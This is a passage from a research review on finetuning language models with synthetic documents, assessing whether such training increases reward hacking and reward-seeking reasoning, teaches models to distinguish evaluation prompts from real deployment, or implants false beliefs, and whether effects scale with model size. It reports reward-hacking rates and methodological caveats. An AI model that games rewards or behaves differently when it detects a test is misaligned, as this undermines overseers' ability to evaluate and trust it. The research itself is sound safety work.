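The test tasks tempted the model to cheat. In one, the model wrote a persuasive review of a phone from a list of specifications, and a grading model checked whether the review exaggerated features or played down faults. A second check looked for reward-seeking reasoning in the notes the model wrote before answering. The prompt began with example exchanges in which the assistant behaved well.

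The documents that described reward hacking made it more common in every model except L, and those that denied it made it rarer in every model except S. Reward-seeking reasoning showed a much clearer trend with size, increasing more in larger models after training on the documents that described reward hacking. The table gives the XL and Haiku models' scores before and after finetuning, from which the shifts in log-odds are calculated.

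| Measure and documents | XL | Shift in nats | Haiku | Shift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, documents describe it | 4.7% to 9.1% | +0.71 | 4.1% to 7.2% | +0.60 |
| Reward hacking, documents deny it | 4.7% to 3.5% | −0.31 | 4.1% to 2.9% | −0.36 |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, documents describe hacking | 0.5% to 7.3% | +2.75 | 0.1% to 4.5% | +3.85 |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, documents deny hacking | 0.5% to 2.2% | +1.50 | 0.1% to 0.3% | +1.10 |

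A series of models from one developer is a good basis for comparing sizes. But without parameter counts, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a slope against size or compare their sizes with those of other models.

The choice of scale also matters for the clean trend with size. Documents describing reward hacking raised reward-seeking reasoning by 6.8 percentage points in XL and 4.4 in Haiku, but Haiku had the larger increase in nats. Haiku is not part of the series, so this comparison is not evidence about size, but it shows that two models can rank differently on the two scales when their baselines are a fraction of a percent. All the models started below 1%, where a handful of responses can change the log-odds a lot, so the size trend might look different in nats.

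Scores at the small end of the series partly reflect competence. Between 10% and 15% of the S model's responses were unrelated to the request or drifted off task, both before and after finetuning. Hu and colleagues suspect this is why the documents that deny reward hacking did not reduce it in this model. The grader also counted some of the S model's responses as reward-seeking when the model was only repeating facts from the documents. Errors that affect one size more than others will distort the trend with size, even if every model gets the same test.

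The example exchanges in the prompt may have hidden a size effect on reward hacking. The examples showed good behavior, while the documents described bad behavior. If larger models follow both more closely, the two effects could have partly canceled, as may have happened in the teacher task. Hu and colleagues compared sizes only on this kind of task and prompt. They tested political flattery and tampering with code tests on Haiku alone, after a further stage of training, so those tests can't settle the matter.

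The timing of the measurement could also matter. In runs that Hu and colleagues checked partway through, reward hacking and the reasoning behind it both peaked after 64 updates, well before the end of the first epoch. They suspect the learning-rate schedule caused this. If the peak comes earlier in some model sizes than in others, comparing them only at the end of training would confound the effect of size with the timing of the peak. Evaluating every size at several checkpoints would show whether the timing differs, without any extra training.

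Finally, Hu and colleagues used two sets of documents and two measures, which gave them four chances to see a rise with model size by luck. One of the four results rose steeply and in order, which is better evidence than order alone. But it was one result out of four, and they call the work preliminary, so there is reason to repeat the experiment before extrapolating from it.

### Documents about evaluation and deployment

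Another experiment returned to the worry behind the chatbot study, that a model might learn from documents how to recognize a safety test. One researcher had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 417 documents of 74 types about the difference between evaluation prompts, which developers use to test a model, and deployment prompts, which come from real users. The researcher finetuned five models on these documents: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and the chat version of Llama-3-70B.

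No model improved significantly on a rephrased version of an existing benchmark, which tested whether the models could tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Two procedural tests required the models to respond differently to the two kinds. GPT-4o improved on both of these, and the Llama chat model improved on one.

This is weak evidence about size, although it looks like a gain for the most capable model. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of its three models, and the two Llama models have the same number of parameters, so the experiment includes only one known size. The researcher trained the OpenAI models with OpenAI's automatic settings, but trained the Llama models through another provider with settings the researcher chose. The comparison also mixes model families, and a base model with chat models.

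An improvement can be statistically significant in GPT-4o but not in GPT-4o mini even if the two models improved by similar amounts. The researcher corrected for multiple tests, which sensibly guards against false positives but also makes small real improvements harder to detect. To support a size trend, the test would have to compare the two models' improvements directly.

GPT-4o may also have learned little new. Before finetuning, it did well on the rephrased test and poorly on the procedural ones, and the researcher suggested that the documents had only prompted it to use an ability it already had. The finetuning also used few documents. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands for belief to appear, but here using more than about 400 gave diminishing or worse results. The models that failed to improve may have trained on too little text, or the settings may have been unsuitable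 for training on more.

In a second version, the researcher used real research papers about the benchmarks instead of synthetic documents. The effect was neutral or slightly negative, perhaps because the English papers made the models favor English when the procedural tests often called for another language. A language shift like this is another way a score can change for reasons unrelated to the described behavior.

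### Studies that keep to one size

Few studies in this literature deliberately compare model sizes. Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) each used a single size. *Shallow Beliefs* finetuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior.

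These results can't be combined to show a trend with model size. *Shallow Beliefs* used about 200 million tokens of documents, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues normally used for a claim, and the behaviors and tests were different. Its learning rate of $10^{-5}$ was also a hundredth of the LoRA rate that O'Neill and colleagues found best for ordinary finetuning. The rates may not be comparable, since they depend on other LoRA settings, but they show how much training recipes vary between studies.

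Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, report a clear rising trend with the amount of training data instead of model size. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a special part of the prompt, and then tested whether the model would accept new facts placed there. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated a new fact as true without citing the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

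Most of their work used Qwen3-8B, with similar trends on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Agreement across three developers' models suggests that the data trend isn't peculiar to one family, but models of nearly equal size can't show whether it would be steeper or flatter at 70B. In early tests on auditing models for bad behavior, their method gave no benefit, partly because the small model often already acted as if it believed facts stated in an ordinary prompt. A larger model might not, which would leave the documents more room to make a difference. A comparison of sizes would therefore need that prompted baseline for every model.
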